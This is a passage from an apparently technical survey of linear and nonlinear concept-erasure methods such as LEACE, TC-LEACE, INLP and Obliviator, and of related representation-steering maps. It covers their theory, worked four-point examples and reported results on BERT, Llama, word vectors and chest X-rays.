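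Most of this leakage is nonlinear, which neither method is guaranteed to prevent. Part of the linear leakage also comes from sampling error. When He and colleagues fitted the methods on the same X-rays they later attacked, a linear attacker scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The dependence the proof predicts is therefore present, but it is much smaller than the leakage to nonlinear attackers.

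TC-LEACE's main advantage is that it does less damage. LEACE lowered the linear pneumothorax classifier's AUC by 0.176, and TC-LEACE lowered it by only 0.042. As in the nurses example, AUC fell most for the typical cases, here pneumothorax patients with a tube. Before removal, the AUC for distinguishing them from healthy patients without a tube was 0.949, compared with 0.886 for pneumothorax patients without a tube. After LEACE, the AUCs were 0.614 and 0.808, so patients with a tube had become harder to detect than those without. After TC-LEACE, the AUCs were 0.887 and 0.854.

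SPLINCE's results for retrained linear classifiers differed from LEACE's by at most 0.009. Another method subtracts the average difference between the groups from each image according to its tube label. It raised a nonlinear attacker's AUC within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the untreated representations.

He and colleagues also derive an estimate of the damage that one can make before removing anything. If a linear score is normally distributed with equal variance in every group, and its AUC for the task is $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{2})$ within each attribute group, then guarding over the whole data set changes the AUC for the typical pairs, such as female nurses against male surgeons, to

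$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\,\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Delta$ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average scores of the two task classes. For an AUC of 0.90 within each group and a $\beta$ of 0.77, the formula gives about 0.62. Atypical pairs, such as male nurses against female surgeons, become easier to distinguish, but there are fewer of them.

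The hospital data contain only one task and one attribute, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. He and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on photographs of faces, using four image networks and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. The estimated damage from LEACE differed from the measured damage by about 0.003 in AUC on average. In the third of pairs with the strongest correlation, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the damage from LEACE. It made little difference in the middle third and did very slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest third. Over all 85 pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

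## The exact condition for linear removal and the least distorting way to meet it (2023)

SPLINCE and TC-LEACE both modify LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a 2023 method that removes an attribute in a single step. LEACE rests on a theorem that gives the exact condition for linear guarding. Before the theorem, researchers usually checked a projection by training another classifier and seeing whether that classifier failed. The theorem lets them compute a property of the data instead, and it also shows which projections will succeed.

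### Equal class means

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues judge a predictor by its loss, which measures how bad a score is for an example with a given label. They allow any loss that is convex in the scores, meaning that the loss at the average of two scores is never higher than the average of the two losses. Examples include the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression, squared error and the loss of a support vector machine. Because accuracy does not correspond to a convex loss, a classifier can sometimes be more accurate than guessing even when it does not improve on guessing under any convex loss.

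Write $X$ for the representation and $Z$ for the label, with one entry per class that is 1 for members of the class and 0 for everyone else. The theorem states that three conditions are equivalent:

- For every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction.
- Every class has the same average vector, $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i] = \mathbb{E}[X]$.
- Every entry of $X$ has zero covariance with every entry of $Z$, so the matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$ of these covariances is zero.

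The first condition is the 2023 definition of linear guarding. To see that equal means imply it, let $\mu$ be the common average and take any linear predictor $Wx + b$. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the class's average score, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. That average score is $W\mu + b$ for every class, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(WX + b,\ Z)] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(W\mu + b,\ Z)]$$

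The right-hand side is the expected loss of a predictor that always outputs $W\mu + b$. So for any linear predictor, there is a constant predictor that does at least as well.

For the converse, a single loss is enough. Take cross-entropy with two classes, and let $Z = 1$ for a share $p$ of the examples, whose average vector is $\mu_1$. The best constant prediction is the probability $p$. Starting from there, with all weights at zero, the slope of the expected loss with respect to the weights is

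$$\mathbb{E}[(p - Z)X] = p\,(\mu - \mu_1) = -\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z)$$

If $\mu_1$ differs from $\mu$, the slope of the loss is not zero, so a small step downhill gives a linear predictor with a lower loss than the constant predictor. The two averages must therefore be equal if no linear predictor does better than the constant one. With more classes, the same calculation applies to each class.

The slope formula also shows why zero covariance is equivalent to equal class means. In general, the covariance of $X$ with the label entry for class $j$ is the class's share of the data times $\mu_j - \mu$, the class average minus the overall average, so it is zero only if the two averages are equal.

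Another equivalent condition, which concerns fairness, is that every linear predictor has the same average score in every group. The share of each group that scores above a threshold can still differ. In the population of nurses and surgeons, women and men both averaged zero after mean projection, but 80% of the women and 20% of the men scored above zero.

### Which directions a projection must delete

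Suppose one applies a matrix $P$ and a constant vector $b$ to every representation. The covariance with the label becomes

$$\mathrm{Cov}(PX + b,\ Z) = P\,\Sigma_{XZ}$$

The map therefore linearly guards the attribute exactly when $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$. This means $P$ must delete every column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$, each of which points from the overall average to one class average. The differences between the class averages and the overall average add up to zero when weighted by class size, so for $k$ classes they span at most $k - 1$ dimensions. This is why LEACE deleted only 17 directions when it removed 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT.

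With two classes, the only direction to delete is the difference between the class means. Mean projection deletes this direction, so it meets the condition on the data used to compute the means. SAL, the orthogonal method from the language-model experiments, also meets it if it removes all the directions in $\Sigma_{XZ}$, and with two classes it is the same as mean projection.

A single round of INLP generally does not meet the condition, because the classifier's weight vector is rarely parallel to the difference between the class means. INLP then needs more rounds, until that difference is a linear combination of the weight vectors it has removed.

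The condition extends to numerical attributes, such as age, if one judges predictors by squared error. The attribute can then have many entries, which can make removal very destructive. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026), for example, treats an entire second embedding as the attribute. If $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is square and invertible, the only matrix with $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$ is the zero matrix, so LEACE must erase the whole representation. This happens even if every covariance is small, because the condition requires the same deletion for a weak relationship as for a strong one.

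### The LEACE formula

Many matrices satisfy $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$, including the zero matrix. LEACE selects the one that minimizes the mean squared change to the vectors, $\mathbb{E}\lVert PX + b - X \rVert^2$. It treats a vector $x$ in five steps:

1. Centre it by subtracting the average vector $\mathbb{E}[X]$.
2. Whiten it by multiplying by $S = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^+$, where $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of all the vectors. Whitened vectors have variance 1 in every direction in which the data vary, and their entries are uncorrelated.
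3. Project it orthogonally onto the columns of $S\Sigma_{XZ}$. This keeps only the part that correlates with the attribute.
4. Unwhiten that part by multiplying by $S^+$.
5. Subtract the result from the original $x$.

With $\Pi$ for the projection in step 3, the formula is

$$r(x) = x - S^+\,\Pi\,S\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

The transformation can be written as $Px + b$, where $P = I - S^+\Pi S$ and $b = \mathbb{E}[X] - P\,\mathbb{E}[X]$. The bias $b$ keeps the average vector unchanged. Without it, every vector would also shift by the part of the average that $P$ deletes, which does nothing to hide the attribute.

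Whitening makes the minimization easy. Each entry of the centred $X$ is a weighted sum of whitened entries $V_j$, with some weights $s_{ij}$. Rotate the whitened coordinates so that only the first $\ell$ of them correlate with $Z$. A linear replacement for entry $i$ has other weights, $a_{ij}$, and because the $V_j$ are uncorrelated with variance 1, its mean squared error is

$$\sum_j (a_{ij} - s_{ij})^2$$

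To have zero covariance with $Z$, the replacement must give zero weight to the first $\ell$ whitened entries. Nothing restricts the other weights, so the best choice is to leave them unchanged.

This argument treats each entry separately, so the solution does not depend on how much each entry counts towards the total. Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE minimizes the mean squared change for every distance based on an inner product, not just the ordinary one. LEACE therefore avoids the problem of units that affects orthogonal projections. Stretching or shearing the coordinates, applying LEACE and converting back gives the same result as applying LEACE directly. INLP and mean projection do not have this property.

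LEACE needs only averages and covariances, which a program can update as the data arrive. On BERT's vectors of biographies, it reduced gender classifiers to chance accuracy while changing the vectors only slightly. R-LACE came close to this result, but LEACE was about a hundred times faster.

### Four points

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the difference between the methods with four equally likely points. The points $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, 0)$ have the label $+1$, and $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, -2)$ have the label $-1$. The second entry of each point is the first entry plus the label. The first entry alone is unrelated to the label. The class means are $(0, 1)$ for the label $+1$ and $(0, -1)$ for the label $-1$.

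Subtracting the first entry from the second recovers the label exactly, so INLP's first round deletes the direction $(-1, 1)$. The table compares the result with those of mean projection, which deletes the second entry, and LEACE.

| Point and label | After one INLP round | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), +1 | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0), −1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
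| (−1, 0), +1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2), −1 | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Linearly guarded | No | Yes | Yes |

After one round of INLP, the class means still differ, at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(-0.5, -0.5)$, and a new classifier can get three of the four points right. A second round removes the only remaining dimension and moves all four points to the origin, for a total mean squared change of 3. Mean projection and LEACE both put each positive point on top of a negative one, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can separate the classes. LEACE does this with half the mean squared change of mean projection.

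The steps for $(1, 2)$ show how. The average is already zero, and the covariance matrix and the whitening matrix are

$$\Sigma_{XX} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{\sqrt{5}}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Whitening turns the four points into the corners of a square and moves $(1, 2)$ to about $(0.45, 1.34)$. The part of this vector that correlates with the label is $(-0.45, 0.89)$. Unwhitening turns that part into $(0, 1)$, and subtracting it from $(1, 2)$ leaves $(1, 1)$.

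LEACE gives a lower average squared distance than mean projection, but it can move individual points farther. Mean projection moves two points by 2 and leaves the other two where they were, while LEACE moves all four by 1. The average distance moved is 1 for both methods, but the average squared distance is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE.

### What the orthogonal projection minimizes

The example shows why the nearest-point argument by Ravfogel and colleagues does not prove that orthogonal projection is the least distorting way to guard an attribute. The argument assumes a fixed output subspace, but linear guarding determines only which directions $P$ must delete, so its output can lie in a different subspace.

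The output of an orthogonal projection must be at right angles to whatever it deletes, so deleting the second direction in the example forces the second entry to zero. An oblique projection can delete the same direction and still give the second entry a nonzero value. LEACE sets that entry to the best linear estimate that does not use the label, which here is the first entry. It can do so because the two entries are correlated.

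When the attribute has two values and the data are centred, the three methods differ only in how they combine the vector $c$ of covariances with the label and the vector $a = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}c$ of regression weights.

| Method | Matrix |
|---|---|
| One INLP round with a regression classifier | $I - aa^\top/(a \cdot a)$ |
| Mean projection | $I - cc^\top/(c \cdot c)$ |
| LEACE | $I - ca^\top/(a \cdot c)$ |

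LEACE uses INLP's direction to measure how much to remove and mean projection's direction to remove it. Its output lies in the nullspace of $a$, as INLP's does. In the example, this is the diagonal line where both entries are equal. INLP moves each point to the nearest point on the line, as the 2020 proof shows, and its mean squared change is only 0.5, but the class means remain different. LEACE moves each point parallel to the difference between the class means, so both means end up at the same point on the line. All three matrices are the same if $c$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma_{XX}$, for example when the entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

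Oracle LEACE, from the same paper, can change the vectors less than LEACE does, but it needs each vector's label when it is applied. It subtracts from each vector the part that a regression on the label predicts. For an attribute with two values, its mean squared change is $R^2$ times that of LEACE, where $R^2$ is the share of the label's variance that a linear regression on the representation explains. In the four-point example $R^2$ is 1, so the two methods give the same result. When the representation predicts the label poorly, Oracle LEACE changes the vectors much less than LEACE does.

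EleutherAI, the research group that published the LEACE code, recommends against training deep networks on vectors treated with Oracle LEACE. In the chest X-ray study by He and colleagues, a similar label-based subtraction helped a nonlinear attacker, which illustrates a possible danger.

### Orthogonal and oblique removal in trained networks

The value that LEACE writes into the second entry only copies the first, so it adds no information. By the theorem of Holstege and colleagues, it therefore makes no difference to a linear classifier retrained without a penalty. It can matter when the later layers are not retrained, because a fixed layer that uses the second entry receives zero after mean projection but a plausible value after LEACE.

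Holstege and colleagues tested this on Llama models without retraining them. They gave the models openings such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured how much more likely "he" was than "she" as the next word. Each profession had two scores, one for how strongly stereotypes link it to men and one for how strongly its meaning does, as with "waiter" and "waitress". They removed the stereotype score from the last layer's vectors and then estimated the factor by which each score multiplied the odds of "he", where 1 means no effect.

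| Model | Stereotype factor: before, SAL, LEACE | Factual factor: before, SAL, LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59, 0.80, 0.85 | 15.71, 5.90, 12.14 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84, 0.84, 0.88 | 20.2, 4.81, 16.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98, 0.87, 0.88 | 19.02, 3.50, 7.68 |

Both methods removed most of the effect of stereotypes, but LEACE preserved much more of the factual effect. SPLINCE, which explicitly protects the factual score, kept even more in all three models, with factors from 13.43 to 33.24. In the two Llama 2 models, its factor was well above the original model's. Preserving a covariance therefore does not guarantee that a model's behaviour stays the same.

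Retraining the classifier after removing gender can undo part of the improvement, as it did for the biographies. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's vectors and first kept the original profession classifier. Its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the TPR gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. When they refitted the classifier on the treated vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, about two thirds of the way back to its original value.

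A likely reason is that gender can still be decoded within professions, and a refitted classifier can use it. The refitted figure is also fairer to compare with INLP's gap of 0.095, because INLP's developers retrained the last layer too.

### Removing an attribute at every layer

When Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from every layer of the LLaMA and Pythia models, they had to fit the projections in layer order, because changing one layer alters the input to all later layers. A projection fitted to the original network may therefore miss part of the attribute in the altered one. They fitted the projections on about 4.2 million tokens and tested them on as many, using part-of-speech tags from an automatic tagger.

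LEACE and SAL delete the same directions from a given set of vectors, but LEACE uses an oblique projection and SAL an orthogonal one, so comparing them in this experiment is another test of the two kinds of removal. SAL did more damage in all seven models, by between 0.60 bits per byte in Pythia 6.9B (3.57 for LEACE, 4.17 for SAL) and 1.51 in LLaMA 7B. Part of the difference may arise because SAL also lacks the bias term and so shifts the average vector at every layer.

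Part of speech is a very broad attribute, and Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower ones. Later studies have applied the procedure to other attributes. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) uses it on the speaker's gender in speech-recognition models. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) removes two kinds of syntactic information from networks for translation and semantic parsing to test whether they rely on syntax.

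### When vectors grow

An orthogonal projection never makes a vector longer, but an oblique one can. In the four-point example, LEACE moves $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, which increases its length from 1 to 1.41.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, derive how large the growth must be when a linear map keeps one direction and deletes a similar one. Let $u$ and $v$ be vectors of length one whose cosine is $\rho$, and suppose that $Pu = u$ and $Pv = 0$. The vector $u - \rho v$ has length $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$, and $P$ maps it to $u$, which has length one. Some vectors must therefore grow by a factor of at least

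$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}$$

The factor is 1.67 for a cosine of 0.8 and about 7 for a cosine of 0.99. If the two directions lie on the same line, no linear map can keep one and delete the other. Samanta and colleagues tested this case on 30 small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers, with features A and B at opposite ends of one axis. LEACE reduced the AUC of the network's output for B from 0.853 to 0.502, but it also more than doubled the error on A, from 0.0203 to 0.0440.

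In the first experiments on language models, removal at every layer made the vectors at some layers grow until the computation broke down. Belrose and colleagues therefore check whether LEACE's matrix $P$ increases the total variance of the vectors. If it does, they replace it with a mixture of $P$ and the orthogonal projection $Q$ that deletes the same directions:

$$P' = \alpha P + (1 - \alpha)\,Q$$

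Choosing $\alpha$ so that the total variance stays the same solved the problem in practice. The mixture of $P$ and $Q$ still guards the attribute, because $P\Sigma_{XZ}$ and $Q\Sigma_{XZ}$ are both zero, and in mean square it never changes the vectors more than $Q$ does.

In exact arithmetic, however, the check should never find any growth. LEACE splits each centred entry into two uncorrelated parts and keeps one of them, so no entry's variance can increase on the fitting data. The excess variance presumably came from numerical error. Individual vectors can still grow, especially if they are unlike the fitting data.

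### From erasing to steering

Researchers also edit a model's internal vectors to change what it writes, a practice called steering. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) explain that erasure may be unsuitable for steering because a language model without any information about toxicity may be unable to distinguish toxic from harmless text. It could even write toxic text more often. They instead move one group's vectors towards the other group's and leave the second group's vectors unchanged.

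The condition is still that both group means must be equal afterwards. The affine map that meets it with the smallest mean squared change adds the difference between the two means to every vector of the first group. In the four-point example, adding $(0, 2)$ to the two negative points places them exactly on the positive ones. Researchers were already steering models by adding such differences, and this result gives a reason for the practice. EleutherAI reached the related conclusion that edits along the difference between the means are optimal in the worst case.

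Equal means leave the spread of the two groups unchanged. Singh and colleagues therefore derive a second map, which also gives the first group the covariance matrix of the second. If $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the two covariance matrices and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ the means, it sends a vector $x$ of the first group to

$$\mu_2 + \Sigma_1^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\,\Sigma_2\,\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\,\Sigma_1^{-1/2}\,(x - \mu_1)$$

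For normal distributions, this map turns one group's distribution into the other's with the smallest mean squared change to the representations. When the covariances are equal, the matrix in front of $x - \mu_1$ is the identity, and the map only adds the mean difference. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) notes that steering with mean differences implicitly assumes equal covariances.

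Singh and colleagues compared the maps on the biographies by moving male vectors towards female ones and then training a new profession classifier. The table gives the RMS TPR gap, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Untreated | LEACE | Means matched | Means and covariances matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 (79.9%) | 0.137 (79.7%) | 0.141 (79.7%) | 0.093 (78.5%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 (67.6%) | 0.093 (67.0%) | 0.094 (67.0%) | 0.070 (66.0%) |
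| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 (78.6%) | 0.133 (79.5%) | 0.139 (79.7%) | 0.085 (78.3%) |

LEACE and mean matching gave almost the same gaps. The reduction was small for BERT and Llama 2, which agrees with the earlier result after refitting. Matching the covariances as well as the means reduced the gap much further and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

It also did well on a version of the neighbour test, where INLP had made little progress. About 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, the share expected by chance. Singh and colleagues prove a related result, that after the treatment the mean squared distance between the representations of two people of the same gender equals that between the representations of a woman and a man.

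Applying these maps requires knowing which group a vector belongs to. For gender, Singh and colleagues predicted the group with a nonlinear classifier that was 96.8% accurate. For toxicity, they applied the map whenever a vector was closer to the toxic average than to the non-toxic one. In the large version of GPT-2, the share of completions rated toxic fell from 25% to 16% with matched means and to 9% with matched covariances. The text also became less fluent. Its perplexity under a larger model rose from 24.66 to 28.00 with matched means and to 30.7 with matched covariances. A method that trains extra models to guide the output did better on both measures, with 2% of completions rated toxic and a perplexity of 27.15.

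Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, instead extend LEACE's covariance condition, which gives maps that need no labels during use. They first show that the common practice of subtracting a vector's component along the mean difference is LEACE for data with zero mean and an identity covariance matrix. They then replace the requirement of zero covariance with a different target. For one source concept, such as "horse", and one target concept, such as "motorcycle", let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the covariances of the vectors with the two labels, and let $a_1 = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}c_1$. The smallest change that gives the source label the target's covariance uses the matrix

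$$A = I + \frac{(c_2 - c_1)\,a_1^\top}{a_1 \cdot c_1}$$

This is LEACE when $c_2 = 0$. When $c_2 = -c_1$, it reverses the sign of the covariance with the label, and Gaintseva and colleagues call this variant LEACE-Switch. In the four-point example, LEACE-Switch swaps each point with one that has the opposite label: $(1, 2)$ with $(1, 0)$, and $(-1, 0)$ with $(-1, -2)$.

Such an exchange is undesirable when only one concept should change into the other. Gaintseva and colleagues tested this on SDXL, an image generator, and scored how well the images matched the words "horse" and "motorcycle". For horse prompts, LEACE-Switch and MidSteer both raised the motorcycle score from 49.1 to about 69. For motorcycle prompts, LEACE-Switch produced horses and lowered the motorcycle score from 70.7 to 53.3, while MidSteer left it at 70.7.

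Gaintseva and colleagues also tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, multiplying the change by five. MidSteer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 without reducing the helpfulness score, while LEACE-Switch lowered toxicity only to 0.346. Ordinary steering at the same strength left toxicity at 0.380 and reduced the score for unrelated topics from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10. The proof of minimal change applies only at a strength of one, so it does not cover these results. The covariance condition still gave a good direction for the edit, but they found its size by trial and error.

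## What can still be recovered after linear removal (2020 to 2026)

LEACE and mean projection give every attribute group the same average vector, but the groups can still differ in spread or shape, and a nonlinear classifier can use those differences. This is how Ravfogel and colleagues still recovered gender from GloVe vectors with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP. Haghighatkhah and colleagues ran the same test, with a one-hidden-layer network, after a single mean projection and got 81.6%. INLP's extra rounds therefore gave no more protection against this network.

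### Four points with the same class means

Suppose four points are equally likely, with label +1 at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and label −1 at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Both class means are $(0, 0)$, so by the equal-means theorem no linear predictor beats a constant one under any convex loss. LEACE would leave all four points where they are, even though each point's position determines its label.

A nonlinear classifier can recover the label at every point by multiplying the two entries. A linear classifier with a shifted threshold can also do better than guessing. For example, the rule "answer +1 if $x_1 + x_2 > 1$" is right at three of the four points.

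A linear classifier with four classes can also leak the label. If its weights are $(1, 1)$, $(-1, 1)$, $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, -1)$, the highest-scoring class identifies the point's quadrant, so anyone who sees only the predicted class can determine the label.

### Loss, accuracy and ranking

The threshold rule is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant guess, but it doesn't lower the loss because its one mistake has a large loss. With $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ as the score of a logistic classifier, the loss is 0.31 at each of the three correct points and 3.05 at $(-1, -1)$, for an average of 1.00. A constant probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Shrinking the weights and the constant brings the average closer to 0.69 but never below it. The four points are therefore linearly guarded under the 2023 definition but not under the 2020 one.

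*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) illustrates the same gap between accuracy and loss with a classifier that always gives the correct label a probability just above one half. It is perfectly accurate, but its loss is almost that of guessing. The loss stays this high only if the weights are fixed, because multiplying them by a large number would bring it close to zero without changing the predictions. Guarding by loss therefore rules out perfect linear accuracy but not near-perfect accuracy, as in the earlier example with one outlier among 200 words.

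AUC, which measures ranking, can disagree with both. On the four points, every linear score has an AUC of exactly 0.5, because each class's scores are symmetric around zero. In the outlier example, the AUC is 0.99 even though the class means are equal. When one class is rare, AUC can also reveal a leak that doesn't show up in accuracy. About 93% of the chest X-rays studied by He and colleagues showed no tube, so a score could rank patients with tubes well above most others even if no threshold on it were more accurate than always answering "no tube". A report that an attribute is "at chance" is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure.

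### What a predicted class can reveal

In many systems, the treated vector stays inside and only the predicted class is visible. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell asked whether that class can reveal the attribute. They measure leakage as the amount by which the best predictor in a family $\mathcal{V}$ reduces the expected log loss compared with the best constant prediction:

$$\min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(Z)\big]\ -\ \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_X(Z)\big]$$

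Here $q(Z)$ is the probability that a constant prediction gives to the true label, and $f_X(Z)$ is the probability that the predictor $f$ computes for it from $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the difference is ordinary mutual information, and no processing of $X$ can increase it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only log-linear models, such as logistic regression, processing can increase it by performing a computation that those models cannot.

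Their first theorem covers an attribute with two values and a task classifier with two classes. It restricts the models to two output probabilities, $\delta$ and $1 - \delta$. If the representation leaks less than $\varepsilon$ to such models, the predicted class also leaks less than $\varepsilon$. This holds because an observer of a two-valued output can only copy, flip or ignore it. Each option amounts to a linear threshold on the representation, which the guarding already covers.

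The theorem needs the restriction to two probabilities. With $\delta$ fixed, the leakage equals the gain in accuracy over guessing times $\log(\delta/(1-\delta))$, so the theorem is about accuracy. The four points are a counterexample for ordinary log-linear models. The representation leaks nothing to these models, but the output of the rule $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ carries 0.31 bits about the label, because the rule outputs "yes" only at $(1, 1)$.

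Limiting how accurately linear classifiers can predict the group also limits violations of demographic parity. Suppose the two groups are equally large and no linear classifier predicts the group more than $\varepsilon$ better than chance. If a two-class linear task classifier puts a share $a$ of one group and a share $b$ of the other into its first class, the best guess of the group from its output is right with probability $0.5 + |a - b|/2$. So $|a - b|$ is at most $2\varepsilon$, and the differences for both classes add up to at most $4\varepsilon$. On the four points, the threshold rule reaches this limit, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and a total difference of 1.

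This guarantee does not extend to a task classifier with more classes, because choosing the highest of its linear scores is a nonlinear step. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if flat boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain a single attribute value, some multiclass log-linear model reveals almost the entire attribute through its predicted class. This corrects the argument in early work on INLP and amnesic probing that a later linear layer, such as a language model's output layer, could not recover what INLP had removed.

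To test the theory, they used R-LACE to remove gender from BERT's vectors of biographies. Log-linear models then predicted gender at most 2 percentage points better than always guessing the majority gender. For 15 pairs of professions, two-class profession classifiers leaked little about gender, and two-class models trained specifically to reveal it leaked somewhat more. Models trained to reveal gender with four to eight classes recovered it perfectly. Their classes were chosen during training to reveal gender and did not represent professions, so the experiment does not show that an ordinary profession classifier leaks as much.

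### Linear removal in a larger feature space

One way to hide an attribute from nonlinear classifiers is to add nonlinear features to each vector and then remove the attribute linearly. In the four-point example, adding the product $x_1x_2$ as a third entry makes the class means $(0, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 0, -1)$, and mean projection then deletes the new entry. Kernel methods do this with very many features at once. They compute only a kernel, a function that gives the dot product of two points in the larger space, and never the features themselves. Both R-LACE and SAL have kernel versions.

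The example also shows the weakness of this approach, because the first two entries survive the projection and anyone can multiply them again. More generally, kernel removal protects only against classifiers that are linear in the chosen feature space, as *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) points out. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) reports that the protection of kernel R-LACE does not extend to other kinds of nonlinear classifier, and that the method's developers had found that it fails even against the same kernel with different parameters.

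### Moving points to a curved boundary

Iskander and colleagues instead train a neural network $f$ to predict the attribute and move each vector towards the boundary where the network is undecided. The score $f(x)$ is positive for one group, negative for the other and zero at the boundary. Each vector moves by

$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

Here $\nabla f(x)$ is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The method then trains a new network on the moved vectors and repeats the step. If $f$ is linear with no constant term, the formula is the nullspace projection from INLP.

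The step above comes from a loss equal to half the squared score, which moves the most strongly gendered words the most. The usual cross-entropy loss would hardly move them, because its gradient almost vanishes for examples that the network classifies confidently.

For a nonlinear network, one step may not reach the boundary. In the four-point example with $f(x) = x_1x_2$, the point $(1, 1)$ moves to $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the score is 0.25. All four points move halfway to the origin, so the label is as easy to read as before. The experiments used networks whose output is piecewise linear, so the step is exact as long as the vector stays within one piece.

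Iskander and colleagues tested the methods on gender in GloVe vectors. After each removal, they trained a linear and a nonlinear support vector machine.

| Treatment | Linear classifier | Nonlinear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| R-LACE | 53.8% | 92.5% |
| Kernel R-LACE | 60.0% | 96.2% |
| Gradient-based projection | 56.6% | 69.9% |

Kernel R-LACE protected the attribute least, although it was designed for nonlinear removal. The gradient-based method protected it most, even against a type of classifier not used in its training, but 69.9% accuracy is still well above the 50% expected from guessing. The result for INLP is higher than the 85.0% measured in 2020 with a different classifier. These figures are only lower bounds on what a better classifier could recover.

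The improvement largely preserved word meanings. The correlation with human similarity ratings on SimLex-999 fell from 0.400 to 0.387, compared with 0.389 after INLP. Iskander and colleagues also report minimal accuracy losses on later tasks.

### Penalizing every form of dependence

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, uses a measure of statistical dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) instead of relying on the mistakes of one trained classifier. HSIC adds up the squared covariances between nonlinear features of the representation and features of the attribute. For suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian kernel, it is zero exactly when the representation and the attribute are independent, in which case no classifier can use the representation to predict the attribute.

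For $n$ examples, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

The matrix $K$ holds the kernel values for all pairs of representations, $L$ holds those for all pairs of labels, and $H$ subtracts averages. On the four points with labels of 1 and −1, a linear kernel gives zero because the class means are equal. The Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\lVert x - x' \rVert^2/2)$ gives 0.187, so it detects the dependence that the linear kernel misses.

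Obliviator alternates between two steps. It first trains an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute while keeping the HSIC high with the original vectors, the previous round's vectors and, if available, the task labels. It then chooses new features that correlate strongly with the information to be kept and have zero covariance with the attribute. The second step is a nullspace projection in a kernel's feature space.

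Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on the biographies and on two sets of tweets with the author's race as the attribute. They trained several nonlinear classifiers on the treated vectors and reported the most accurate one. Obliviator brought that accuracy close to the majority guess on all three data sets. The best rival method stayed 12 to 14 percentage points above it with a version of BERT fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points above it with the original BERT and no task labels.

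Removing an attribute with Obliviator lowers task accuracy, especially when the method has no task labels or when the attribute and task overlap more in the data. The loss is smaller for newer models. Akbari and colleagues found only a mild loss on the biographies when they used profession labels and vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model. They conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and is not necessarily inherent. This can be only partly true, because gender and profession are correlated in the biographies themselves.

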